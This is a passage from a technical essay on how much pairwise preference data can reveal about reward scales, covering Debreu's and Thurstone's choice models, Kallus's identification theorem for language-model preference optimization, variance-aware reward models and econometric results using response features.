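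Because the rewards fill the interval, this equation holds whenever s, t and s + t lie between −L and L. This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions multiply t by a positive constant.

If we divide L into n equal steps, adding all of them gives m(L) = n·m(L/n), and adding only j of them gives m(jL/n) = (j/n)·m(L). So m is proportional to the gap whenever the gap is a rational fraction of L. Any other gap lies between two such fractions, which can be as close together as we like, and because m is increasing, its value at that gap lies between its values at the two fractions. Therefore m(t) = ct, where c = m(L)/L is positive. Negative differences follow the same rule because m(−t) = −m(t).

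It follows that r′(A) − r′(B) = c(r(A) − r(B)) for every pair, so r′ is c times r plus a constant. Conversely, every reward of this form fits the choices with the link G(t) = F(t/c). The choices therefore identify the reward up to a positive affine transformation.

The result is the same when the link's shape is known but its spread is not, so with unlimited data on a sufficiently rich set of responses, knowing the shape doesn't narrow down the rewards any further. The choices also determine the shape, because once the rewards are on a scale, plotting each pair's choice probability against its reward difference traces out the link, up to a horizontal stretch.

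The proof relies on many different gaps adding up in many ways. Three responses give only one useful equation, m(a) + m(1 − a) = m(1), which many increasing functions satisfy.

### Debreu's conditions

The proof starts from choices that a common link fits. The economist Gerard Debreu gave conditions on the probabilities themselves that guarantee such a link, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, published in 1958. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states the two conditions, which apply to any responses W, X, Y and Z:

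- Quadruple condition: P(W over X) ≥ P(Y over Z) exactly when P(W over Y) ≥ P(X over Z).
- Solvability: if P(W over X) ≥ p ≥ P(W over Y), where p lies strictly between 0 and 1, then there is some response Z with P(W over Z) = p.

The quadruple condition comes from rearranging an inequality. If r(W) − r(X) is at least r(Y) − r(Z), then r(W) − r(Y) is at least r(X) − r(Z). In the four-response table, for example, C beats D more often than B beats A, and C also beats B more often than D beats A. If only one of these inequalities were reversed, no common link could fit the table.

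Solvability requires that if W beats one response 60 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent of the time, then for every rate in between, such as 70 or 80 per cent, there is a response that W beats at that rate. Debreu proved that if both conditions hold, a reward and a strictly increasing link exist. Davidson and Marschak add that the reward is unique up to a linear change of scale.

Their own version of the theorem suggests how to build the scale. It assumes, among other things, that any two responses A and C have a stochastic midpoint, a response M such that C beats M exactly as often as M beats A. M's reward must then be halfway between theirs. In the example, both probabilities would be 0.818, but the analyst needs to know only that they are equal. Finding the midpoint of each half then gives quarters, and so on, without requiring a formula for the link.

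The quadruple condition is necessary but not sufficient for a common link, a result Ryan credits to a 1964 paper by the logician Dana Scott. In a finite set, a longer chain of inequalities can be contradictory even though every group of four responses satisfies the condition. Davidson and Marschak instead write down every inequality between gaps, which for ten responses means ranking 45 gaps, and check whether any rewards satisfy them all.

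Solvability, by contrast, is sufficient but not necessary. In Ryan's counterexample, rewards fill the range from 0 to 1, and the chooser picks the option with the higher reward with probability 3/4 plus a quarter of the difference in rewards. No pair has a probability between 1/2 and 3/4, so solvability fails, yet a common link fits by construction. The proof by Cauchy's equation still applies because it requires the rewards to fill an interval but allows jumps in the link.

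Another of Ryan's examples shows why the link must be strictly increasing. The probability rises linearly with the reward difference until it reaches 3/4, and then stays there. Solvability and strong stochastic transitivity both hold, but the quadruple condition fails because all gaps beyond the limit give the same probability. To learn about the larger gaps, the analyst would have to ask such a rater to compare closer responses.

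Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* bases the study of stochastic choice on a result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. If we plot each pair as a point, with the first response's reward on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, pairs that share a first response lie on a vertical line, and pairs that share a second response lie on a horizontal one. Under a common link, pairs with equal choice probabilities lie on parallel diagonals. An increasing transformation of the rewards that takes 1, 2 and 4 to 4, 8 and 10 would keep the vertical and horizontal lines straight but bend the diagonals.

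### The scale depends on using differences

Rewards are unique up to a positive affine transformation only because the model is written in terms of reward differences. Ratios of Bradley and Terry's worths describe the same choices, where a worth is the exponential of a reward. Equal reward differences correspond to equal ratios of worths, but worths are not a positive affine transformation of rewards. Baccelli and Mongin use this exponential example to show that such a scale is cardinal only relative to a chosen form of representation.

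They also doubt that a larger difference on the scale means a stronger preference. The conditions in Debreu's theorem concern only choice probabilities, so interpreting differences as strength of preference requires a further argument. Without one, a larger difference means only that the rater chooses more consistently. Whether such a scale is the right one for averaging rewards is a separate question.

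### Kallus's theorem for language models

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves a version of the result for language models. In its model, the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₀ is an unknown increasing function of the reward difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀), and the function is the same for every prompt x. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number, the reward difference.

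Kallus works with candidate scores h(x, y), each derived from a possible trained model. With the usual penalty for differing from the original model, h is the logarithm of the trained model's probability for the response divided by the original model's, plus a constant. The true reward is a positive multiple of the best model's score, h*, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Assumption 4 in the paper, the identification condition, concerns any candidate h whose score differences can be turned into those of h* by some non-decreasing function m, for every pair that can occur in the data. It requires that h*(x, y) = a·h(x, y) + b(x), with a ≥ 0. So a candidate that fits the choices can differ from the truth only by a single scale for all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. Kallus then looks for the best model within a fixed distance of the original, and neither the scale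 nor the constants affect which model that is.

Theorem 3 gives conditions under which the assumption holds. It assumes that the scores are bounded and that the data cover the responses that the original model can write. It also places a condition on every candidate score. Let M be the largest score difference that the candidate produces. There must be a positive number δ such that, for any u between −M and M and any v between −δ and δ with u + v also between −M and M, some prompt has three responses whose consecutive score differences are u and v. All three pairs of these responses must be able to occur in the data.

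The proof again leads to m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). The condition covers only small values of v, so Kallus reaches larger ones by taking many small steps. With only two responses per prompt, no such sums arise, and the only remaining constraint on m is m(−t) = −m(t).

The three responses may belong to a different prompt for each combination of u and v, which makes the condition easier to meet. A triple of tax answers might supply one equation and a triple of poems another, since the link is the same for both. Pooling across prompts is also necessary, because Kallus assumes a finite number of possible responses, so no single prompt can supply every gap in an interval. A real collection of prompts can only fill the interval more and more finely as it grows.

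### One compared pair per prompt

Many preference datasets contain only one pair of responses for each prompt. If no other pairs could ever occur, the richness condition fails no matter how many prompts there are.

Suppose that three prompts have one pair of responses each, with reward differences of 1, 2 and 3, and that the link is logistic. The choice probabilities are then 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953. Differences of 1, 4 and 9 fit equally well if the link takes the square root of a positive difference before applying the logistic function. Collecting more choices on the same pairs would not distinguish the two sets of differences. If the three pairs instead came from three responses to one prompt, with differences of 1 and 2 between consecutive responses, the difference between the outer two would be 3. The squared differences would then fail because 1 + 4 is not 9.

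Even in this dataset, if all prompts share the link, the analyst can tell that the third gap is larger than the second, and the second larger than the first. But the analyst cannot tell whether the third gap is three or nine times the first.

The answer is different if a developer draws two responses at random each time a prompt comes up. Every pair of responses to that prompt then has some chance of appearing. Kallus's condition concerns which pairs can appear, so the sampling process may meet it even if the dataset never contains the same prompt twice.

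A finite dataset of this kind has no closed triangles, so a learning algorithm has to build them from different prompts. For instance, raters might compare a poor answer with a fair one on one prompt, a fair answer with a good one on another, and a poor answer with a good one on a third. These comparisons form a triangle only if the gaps between poor, fair and good are the same for all three prompts, which the reward model has to assume. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly warn that, for reward models in general, comparisons are meaningful only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in training. Developers can rely less on such assumptions by collecting three or more responses to some prompts and having raters compare all the pairs.

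### Dropping the difference form

The claim that only the ordering survives does hold for a weaker model, called simple scalability. Ryan (2018), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, defines it by

P(A over B) = H(r(A), r(B)),

where H rises with the first reward and falls with the second, and H(s, t) + H(t, s) = 1. The common-link model is the special case in which H depends only on s − t. In the general case, a gap of 1 between two excellent responses can produce a different probability from a gap of 1 between two poor ones.

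Ryan proves that any strictly increasing transformation g of the reward then fits equally well. The new function converts the transformed rewards back to the originals before applying H:

H′(s, t) = H(g⁻¹(s), g⁻¹(t)).

Rewards of 1, 2 and 4 therefore explain the same choices as rewards of 4, 8 and 10. The same construction works for any number of responses, even if their rewards fill an interval, so the analyst learns only the ordering of the rewards.

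Ryan also constructs probabilities that fit this model but no common link. The options in the example are lotteries, each with a score between 0 and 1. When the score s of one lottery is at least the score t of another, the first wins with probability

1/2 + s²(s − t)/2.

The factor s² makes a given gap more decisive near the top of the scale. For example, suppose four options, A, B, C and D, have scores of 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0.

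| Comparison | Scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 and 7/8 | 0.5625 |
| C over D | 1/2 and 0 | 0.5625 |
| A over C | 1 and 1/2 | 0.750 |
| B over D | 7/8 and 0 | 0.835 |

Under a common link, the equal probabilities in the first two rows would mean that the reward gap from A to B equals the gap from C to D. The gap from A to C would then equal the gap from B to D, so the last two probabilities would be equal. They are 0.750 and 0.835, so no common link fits, whatever the rewards.

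Simple scalability requires strict stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, then A must beat C more often than A beats B and more often than B beats C. Any three responses that satisfy simple scalability also fit some common link, so within a single prompt it takes at least four responses to show that simple scalability holds but a common link does not. With several prompts, three responses per prompt can be enough. If two prompts have the same probabilities for A over B and for B over C, a shared link requires them to have the same probability for A over C.

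Even simple scalability can fail. Baccelli and Mongin recount an objection by the statistician Leonard Savage about a boy who wavers between a pony and a plain bicycle, slightly favoring the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favoring the bicycle, but he takes the better bicycle over the plain one without hesitation. A steep enough common link can fit these three choices if the probability that he takes the better bicycle over the plain one is just below 1. Now add the same pony with a better saddle, which he would almost always take over the original pony. Under simple scalability, the pony with the better saddle must have a higher reward than the better bicycle, so he should also choose it over the plain bicycle almost every time. But a boy who wavers between a pony and a bicycle would probably still waver if the pony had a better saddle. Two ponies are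 easier to compare than a pony and a bicycle, so the noise in his choices depends on the pair.

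## Noise that differs from pair to pair

A rater can easily see that correcting one spelling mistake improves an essay, but may waver between two essays that take different approaches, even if they differ more in quality. A link function shared by all pairs cannot represent this, because it makes the choice probability depend only on the reward difference. A model that allows each pair its own noise can, but the choice probabilities then determine only the ordering of the rewards.

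*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) gives an example from a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas, and each won half of their direct comparisons. The inmates chose a third, slightly larger rectangle 85 per cent of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time over the one with a different shape. If the same link function applied to every pair, the two rectangles that split their comparisons evenly would have the same reward, and the third would beat both equally often.

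### When only the ordering survives

Suppose each pair has its own link:

P(A chosen over B) = F_AB(r(A) − r(B)),

where F_AB is the distribution function of the noise difference for that pair. Assume that every noise difference has median zero and that every F_AB is strictly increasing. Then F_AB(0) = 1/2, so A wins more than half the time exactly when its reward is higher. The choice probabilities therefore determine the ordering.

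They do not determine anything more. Take the earlier rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for A, B and C with a logistic link. The log-odds are 1 for B over A, 2 for C over B and 3 for C over A. Rewards of 4, 8 and 10 cannot explain these choices under any common link, but they can if the spread of the noise differs between pairs:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Gap in 4, 8, 10 | Spread that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
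| B over A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C over B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C over A | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Dividing each pair's reward difference by its spread gives the observed log-odds. Any other rewards in the right order can give the same log-odds, because the analyst can set each pair's spread to the new reward difference divided by the log-odds. Collecting more responses doesn't help, because each new pair has its own unknown spread.

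The model still rules out some patterns of choice probabilities. He and Natenzon prove that, for a finite set of options, rewards and pair-specific spreads can explain the choice probabilities exactly when the probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

Pooling raters who disagree can violate this condition. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If every rater gives 3 points to the best response, 2 to the next and 1 to the worst, all three responses average 2 points. A's lead over B is 1 point for two-thirds of raters and −2 points for the rest, so its mean is zero but its median is 1.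 Therefore, even if the noise averages to zero, we can't always recover the ordering of the average rewards. Thurstone thought it safe to treat a group of judges like a single judge as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group.

If the median can also differ from pair to pair, the analyst can't recover the ordering either, because any majority could be due to a bias on that pair. When the analyst has measured features of the responses and the median is the same for every pair, the analyst can recover more than the ordering, using a theorem by the econometrician Charles Manski.

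### Unequal and correlated noise in Thurstone's model

Thurstone's general law lies between one common link and unrestricted noise for every pair. It assumes that the perceived values of A and B are normal, with means r(A) and r(B), standard deviations s(A) and s(B), and correlation ρ. Their difference is then normal too, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ·s(A)·s(B))).

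The denominator is the standard deviation of the noise difference. Case V, with its equal and uncorrelated noise, gives every pair the same denominator.

A worked example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* has three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, with uncorrelated noise and ambiguity that increases from A to C. Suppose the standard deviations are 1, 1.5 and 2.25, and B lies 1 unit above A and C lies 1.5 units above B. Judges then prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B equally often, although the second gap is 50 per cent larger.

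The formula also predicts that C beats A 84.5 per cent of the time. All three percentages fit a common link, provided B lies exactly halfway between A and C. An analyst who assumed such a link would conclude that the gaps were equal, and could not discover the mistake from any amount of data on these three specimens.

Correlation also changes the denominator. If the two perceived values rise and fall together, much of the noise cancels in the difference, which makes the pair easy to compare. A negative correlation has the opposite effect, so a given percentage of choices implies a larger gap on the scale. Thurstone connects negative correlation with contrast, as when one weight makes another feel lighter than usual.

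### Savage's pony and two bicycles

Savage's example of the pony and the two bicycles, which Baccelli and Mongin say he sent to Luce in private correspondence, depends on correlated noise. In a numerical version, the plain bicycle has a mean reward of 0, the better bicycle 0.3 and the pony 0.15, and every perceived value has a standard deviation of 1. The two bicycles' noise has a correlation of 0.99, because both appeal more to the boy on days when he feels like cycling. The pony's noise is independent of theirs.

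The noise difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, between the pony and either bicycle, and √(2 − 1.98), or about 0.14, between the two bicycles.

| Comparison | Reward difference | Standard deviation of the noise difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony over plain bicycle | 0.15 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| Better bicycle over pony | 0.15 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| Better bicycle over plain bicycle | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

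An analyst who applies the Bradley–Terry model to the first two rows gets log-odds of about 0.17 for each. Adding them gives a predicted probability of 0.58 that the better bicycle beats the plain one. The true probability of 0.98 corresponds to log-odds of about 4.06, which is 12 times the predicted log-odds.

A steep enough common link can still fit the table, but only because the pony is exactly halfway between the bicycles. If the pony instead has the same mean reward as the plain bicycle, no common link fits. The boy then chooses evenly between those two, but he prefers the better bicycle to the plain one with probability 0.98 and to the pony with probability only 0.58. A common link would make these two probabilities equal, because the plain bicycle and the pony have the same mean reward.

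Language models can easily produce pairs like the two bicycles. A developer might compare an answer with a lightly edited copy, and then compare both with an answer written from scratch. The edited copy may beat the original almost every time because the two share nearly all their features, even if the edit made little difference to quality.

### Counting unknowns against probabilities

Thurstone counted the unknowns in each version of the law. Comparing all pairs of n responses gives n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. The general law has n rewards, n standard deviations and a correlation for every pair. The analyst can set one response's reward to zero and its standard deviation to one, which removes two unknowns.

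| | Formula | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | n(n − 1)/2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 45 |
| Unknowns with a correlation for each pair | n(n − 1)/2 + 2n − 2 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 63 |
| Unknowns with one shared correlation | 2n − 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Unknowns in Case III: no correlation, unequal variances | 2n − 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Unknowns in Case V: no correlation, equal variances | n − 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

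If each pair has its own correlation, every new probability adds another unknown, and Thurstone called the scaling problem insoluble. The problem can be solved with at least five responses if all pairs share one correlation, and with at least four in Case III.

Some of the unknowns in the general law don't affect choices, because the formula uses only the standard deviation of each noise difference. With one standard deviation per pair and n − 1 reward differences, there are n − 2 more unknowns than probabilities after fixing the unit removes one. A set of n rewards also has n − 2 independent ratios between its gaps. The equations therefore don't determine the relative spacing of the rewards, and only inequalities can limit it.

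Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique answer. A pair that splits evenly shows that its two rewards are equal but gives no information about the variances. If all pairs split evenly, Case III cannot determine any of the variances, however many responses there are.

Case III was also laborious to solve by hand. For small differences in spread, Thurstone replaced the square root with a linear approximation, which he called Case IV:

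r(A) − r(B) ≈ 0.707·z·(s(A) + s(B)),

where z is the normal score of the choice probability. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this gives a gap about 2 per cent below the exact one. He expected this version to prove the most useful. Thurstone, in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, later developed a way to estimate the separate spreads and a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

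Even in these simpler cases, choices don't fully determine the noise on single responses. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, calls it well known that Case III and Case V have no unique representation for paired comparisons. For instance, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between all responses produces the same choice probabilities as independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.707. Tsai groups indistinguishable covariance structures into equivalence classes and fully describes the classes that contain Case III and Case V. In a 2001 thesis, *Analysis of Paired Comparison Data Using Monte Carlo EM Algorithms*, Tsai attributes the problem to the data being discrete and concerning only differences.

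Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, extends this analysis to raters who each judge several pairs. Such data can contain more information than the separate percentages for each pair. If each rater keeps the same perceived values for A, B and C throughout, the analyst can use how often raters who prefer A to B also prefer A to C to estimate the correlation between A's lead over B and its lead over C. Repeating this for B and C determines the relative sizes of the three noise differences, and therefore the ratio of the reward gaps. This doesn't work if a rater's perceived values vary independently from one comparison to the next.

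### Limits on correlated noise

Thurstone's general law cannot explain every pattern of choices, because the standard deviations of the noise differences must satisfy the triangle inequality. The standard deviation for A and C is at most the sum of those for A and B and for B and C.

The psychologist Henry Halff proposed a wider class of models in 1976 that keeps this restriction but does not require normal noise. In these moderate utility models,

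P(A chosen over B) = F((r(A) − r(B))/d(A, B)),

where F is an increasing link and d is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. He and Natenzon interpret d as a measure of how different the two options are. The nested logit, which economists use for choices among groups of similar products, is another example. It gives products in different groups a distance of 1 and products in the same group a smaller one. If the two bicycles form a group with distance 0.1, the better one beats the plain one with probability 0.95, while the pony against either bicycle remains close to an even choice.

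The triangle inequality restricts the choices in a simple way. Suppose A's lead over B and B's lead over C, each divided by its distance, are both at least some number v ≥ 0. Adding the two leads gives

r(A) − r(C) ≥ v·d(A, B) + v·d(B, C) ≥ v·d(A, C).

A's lead over C, divided by d(A, C), is therefore also at least v. This means the probability that A beats C must be at least the smaller of the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C. He and Natenzon prove that a slightly stricter condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, is necessary and sufficient for a moderate utility model on a finite set. This condition requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C with a probability greater than the smaller of those two, unless all three probabilities are equal.

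So if A beats B and B beats C, each 95 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 95 per cent of the time. Weak transitivity would allow 51 per cent. The rectangles violate strong transitivity, which a common link requires, but satisfy the moderate condition. The same is true of the choices female túngara frogs made between male calls in an experiment by Lea and Ryan. The frogs preferred call B to call A in 63 per cent of trials, A to C in 84 per cent and B to C in 69 per cent.

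Moderate transitivity becomes much more restrictive as the number of options grows. Suppose all the choice probabilities differ. With three options, weak transitivity allows six rankings of the three probabilities, and moderate transitivity allows four of those six. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the rankings that weak transitivity allows.

This restriction on choices isn't enough to recover the spacing of the rewards if the link is unknown. He and Natenzon prove that the choices determine the order of the rewards and a few comparisons between distances. For example, suppose A beats B more often than A beats C, A beats C more often than B beats C, and B beats C at least half the time. Then A is closer to B than to C. In the version of Savage's example with equal rewards for the pony and the plain bicycle, the better bicycle is therefore closer to the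 plain bicycle than to the pony.

The construction of a moderate utility model uses whole numbers as rewards, but any numbers in the same order would work with suitable distances. For example, A, B and C could have rewards of 4, 8 and 10, with distances of 5 between A and B, 2.22 between B and C, and 6 between A and C. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Dividing each reward gap by its distance gives 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which an increasing link can map to the observed probabilities of 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953.

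If the link is known, the triangle inequality does limit the spacing. Set A's reward to 0 and C's to 1, and let a be B's reward. Under normal noise, the three probabilities require the noise differences to have standard deviations of a/0.616, (1 − a)/1.179 and 1/1.670. These must satisfy the triangle inequality, which restricts a to between about 0.10 and 0.59. In Case III, the variances of the individual responses must also be non-negative, so the square of each standard deviation can be at most the sum of the other two squares, which narrows the range further.

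| Assumption about the noise | Possible values of a |
|---|---|
| Logistic link, same unit for every pair | 1/3 |
| Unknown link, same for every pair | 0 to 1/2 |
| Case III: independent normal noise with unequal variances | about 0.20 to 0.46 |
| Normal noise with any variances and correlations | about 0.10 to 0.59 |
| Moderate utility with an unknown link | 0 to 1 |
| Separate median-zero noise for every pair | 0 to 1 |

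The same three probabilities thus determine a single value for the spacing or give no information about it, depending on what the analyst assumes. Adding a fourth response could narrow the range in Case III to isolated values, since there would be as many equations as unknowns, but it would not narrow the range at all without limits on the noise.

Economists often restore identification by tying rewards and distances to measured attributes. He and Natenzon (2024) give conditions under which choices between options described by such attributes determine both the options' rewards and the distances between them.

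### Reward models that learn a variance

A Bradley–Terry reward model can represent a split vote only by giving the two responses similar rewards. But raters can also split because a response is hard to judge, or because they value different things. Some developers therefore train reward models that output two numbers for each response, a mean and a standard deviation. The model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, published in May 2026, computes the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 as

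Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)).

This is Thurstone's Case III with a neural network supplying the means and standard deviations.

The paper proves that pairwise preferences do not identify the two functions jointly. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves every probability unchanged. For example, means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 0.92, and so do means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5.

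The proof shows that these two changes are undetectable, but it doesn't rule out other undetectable changes. It therefore leaves open whether choices could determine the ratios between the standard deviations. Thurstone's convention of fixing one response's mean and standard deviation rules out exactly these two changes. With enough responses to one prompt, Case III may then have a unique solution.

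Preference datasets usually provide far less information. With a single pair of responses per prompt, one probability has to determine the two unknowns that remain after fixing the zero and the unit, and it can't. Means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.32 also give 0.92, so the choices on that pair don't show which response is noisier. A network can determine this only under the assumption that responses to different prompts with similar features have similar means and standard deviations.

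The paper's experiments are consistent with this. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better response, the two-number model scored 73.2 per cent after training on the MultiPref dataset, against 71.7 for Bradley–Terry. After training on HelpSteer3, it scored 78.7 per cent against 79.4. The learned means and standard deviations were also strongly correlated, which could mean that the model confused the two or that good responses really are harder or easier to judge than bad ones. A simulation with known means and variances gives better evidence of confusion. Models trained only on preferences failed to recover both, but models also trained on labels for individual responses, which the paper calls anchors, could recover them.

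Developers sometimes penalise uncertain responses by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. Multiplying both by the same positive constant would not change which response scores highest. But the model assumes independent noise, and a disturbance shared by all responses to a prompt would cancel in every comparison. A response's standard deviation could therefore be much larger than the model's estimate, and the right penalty would depend on the size of the shared disturbance, which cannot be inferred from pairwise choices.

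### A separate unit for every prompt

Noise may also differ between prompts but be the same for all pairs of responses to one prompt. Raters might agree closely about answers to an arithmetic question and much less about poems. Let τ(x) be the spread of the noise for prompt x, so that

P(y chosen over y′) = F((r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/τ(x)).

Multiplying τ(x) and all the rewards for one prompt by the same positive number c(x) leaves every choice probability unchanged. Like the additive constant b(x), c(x) can differ between prompts. The rewards r(x, y) and c(x)·r(x, y) + b(x) therefore fit the choices equally well, so the unit and the zero of the reward scale can be set separately for each prompt.

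Suppose the better of two arithmetic answers wins 88 per cent of the time (log-odds of 2), and the better of two poems wins 62 per cent of the time (log-odds of 0.5). If the noise has a spread of 1 for both prompts, the reward gap between the arithmetic answers is four times the gap between the poems. If the spread is 0.25 for arithmetic and 4 for poems, the gaps are 0.5 and 2, so the gap between the poems is four times as large.

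Noise whose spread depends only on the prompt loses less information than separate noise for every pair. Dividing each reward by its prompt's spread gives a new reward, r(x, y)/τ(x), that follows a common-link model. If the data are rich enough, Kallus's theorem applies to this new reward, so the choices determine the ratios between reward gaps within a prompt.

The choices do not determine τ(x), so the analyst cannot convert the rescaled rewards back to the original ones. A developer who averages the rescaled rewards over many prompts gives more weight to prompts on which raters choose consistently. If arithmetic has a quarter of the noise of poetry, the same improvement counts four times as much in an arithmetic answer as in a poem.

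## Using features of the responses: results from econometrics

When every pair can have its own noise, each new pair adds an unknown, so comparing more pairs never reveals the gaps between rewards. Econometricians, however, usually have data on features of the options, such as the price and travel time of a bus and a train. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, every pair gives information about the same weights. The choices can then determine the ratios between reward gaps, even if the noise differs from pair to pair.

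### A reward with a few weights

Suppose an analyst scores each response for accuracy on a ten-point scale and records its length in hundreds of words. The linear model assumes that

r(x, y) = w₁·accuracy + w₂·length.

Let z be the list of feature differences between A and B, and w·z the sum of those differences multiplied by their weights. Since w·z is the reward difference,

P(A chosen over B) = F_z(w·z),

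where F_z is the distribution function of the noise difference for pairs whose features differ by z. A thousand responses now have two unknown weights between them instead of a thousand separate rewards. Features of the prompt alone still cancel, so the choices say nothing about their weights.

The analyst still has to restrict the noise, and assuming that it averages zero isn't enough. Suppose A beats B 88 per cent of the time, but the analyst's weights put A's reward 1 below B's. If B's noise minus A's is −2 in 88 per cent of comparisons and about 14.7 in the rest, the difference averages zero and produces these choices. The analyst can construct such noise for every pair, so any weights fit.

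*Binary Response with Bounded Median Dependence* (Tang, 2008) describes two assumptions that do work. One is that the noise is statistically independent of the features. The other, weaker assumption is that the noise has a median of zero whatever the features are.

### Noise that is independent of the features

If the noise is independent of the features, F_z is the same function F for every pair, and the model is the common-link model with a linear reward. Cosslett, Han, Klein and Spady, and Ichimura developed ways to estimate the weights without choosing a formula for F.

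The choice probability changes with A's accuracy at a rate of w₁ times the slope of F, and with A's length at a rate of w₂ times the same slope. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels the slope and leaves w₁/w₂. This works wherever F has a positive slope, provided the features vary continuously. Once the analyst knows the weights up to a positive multiple, they can recover the link from the choice probabilities as before.

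One pair per prompt can be enough because the prompts share feature weights, unlike in the common-link model without features. For example, a pair of tax answers and a pair of poems both help determine the weight on accuracy.

Independence between the noise and the features is a strong assumption about people, though. If raters differ in how much they dislike length, for example, the noise depends on the difference in length between the two responses. A rater whose weight on length is v above the average adds v times the length difference to the noise, so choices between responses of very different lengths are noisier than choices between responses of similar length.

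### Noise with a median of zero

Manski's assumption allows the noise difference to have any distribution, and a different one for each z, as long as its median is always zero. The assumption holds when raters' weights vary symmetrically around w, and also under Thurstone's general law with any variances and correlations.

According to Pakes and Porter's *Moment Inequalities for Multinomial Choice with Fixed Effects* (2019), Manski assumed independent, identically distributed noise across the options in his original 1975 paper, and Fox showed in 2007 that exchangeable noise is enough. Noise is exchangeable if swapping the options' noise terms leaves their joint distribution unchanged. With two options, the difference between the noise terms then has the same distribution as its negative, so its median is zero.

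If F_z is strictly increasing at zero, A wins more than half the time exactly when w·z is positive. Suppose the true weights are 3 per point of accuracy and −2 per hundred words. The table compares a longer response that is one point more accurate with a shorter one. In the third column, the noise is logistic with a spread of 1, and in the fourth, its spread equals the length difference in hundreds of words.

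| Extra words in the more accurate response | Reward difference | Its win rate, constant noise | Its win rate, noise that grows with length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 250 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Both win rates cross one half at 150 words. At that point w₁ + 1.5·w₂ = 0, so one point of accuracy offsets 150 words. An analyst who assumes only that the noise has a median of zero can find this crossing, but cannot interpret the other probabilities without knowing how the noise varies.

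In a graph with the accuracy difference on one axis and the length difference on the other, the pairs that split evenly form a straight line. The line passes through the origin because two responses with identical features have the same reward, so one other point on it gives the ratio of the weights. The signs depend on which side of the line A wins more often. With k features, the analyst needs k − 1 evenly split pairs in independent directions. Weights of 6 and −4 give the same line as 3 and −2, so the choices identify the weights only up to a positive multiple.

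### Linearity supplies the cardinal information

The choices determine more than the ordering here because the reward is assumed to be linear. The noise assumption is the same as in the earlier result, where each pair has its own median-zero noise and the choices determine only the ordering. Without linearity, the choices here would also reveal only which of two responses has the higher reward.

Take three responses with these features:

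| Response | Accuracy | Length (hundreds of words) | Reward with weights 3 and −2 | Reward with weights 6 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The rewards 1, 2 and 4 and the rewards 4, 8 and 10 put the three responses in the same order, so we need other responses to tell the two sets of weights apart. If the weights were 6 and −2, raters would split evenly between two responses when the one that is one point more accurate is also 300 words longer, but they actually split evenly when it is 150 words longer.

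The analyst could instead replace every reward r with 12 − 8/r, which preserves the true ordering of all responses if every reward is positive. With suitable noise for each pair, the transformed rewards fit every choice. They are ruled out only because they are no longer a weighted sum of accuracy and length.

Choices can test part of the linear model. If raters would accept 150 extra words for the second point of accuracy but only 50 for the ninth, responses with equal rewards would not lie on parallel straight lines, and some majorities would contradict the model. But the transformation 12 − 8/r changes only the reward steps between these lines, and with median-zero noise, choices cannot show that the steps are equal. The claim that C's lead over B is twice B's lead over A therefore depends on assuming that each point of accuracy adds the same reward. If the noise were independent of the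 features, the analyst could check the steps as well.

### Which pairs the data must contain

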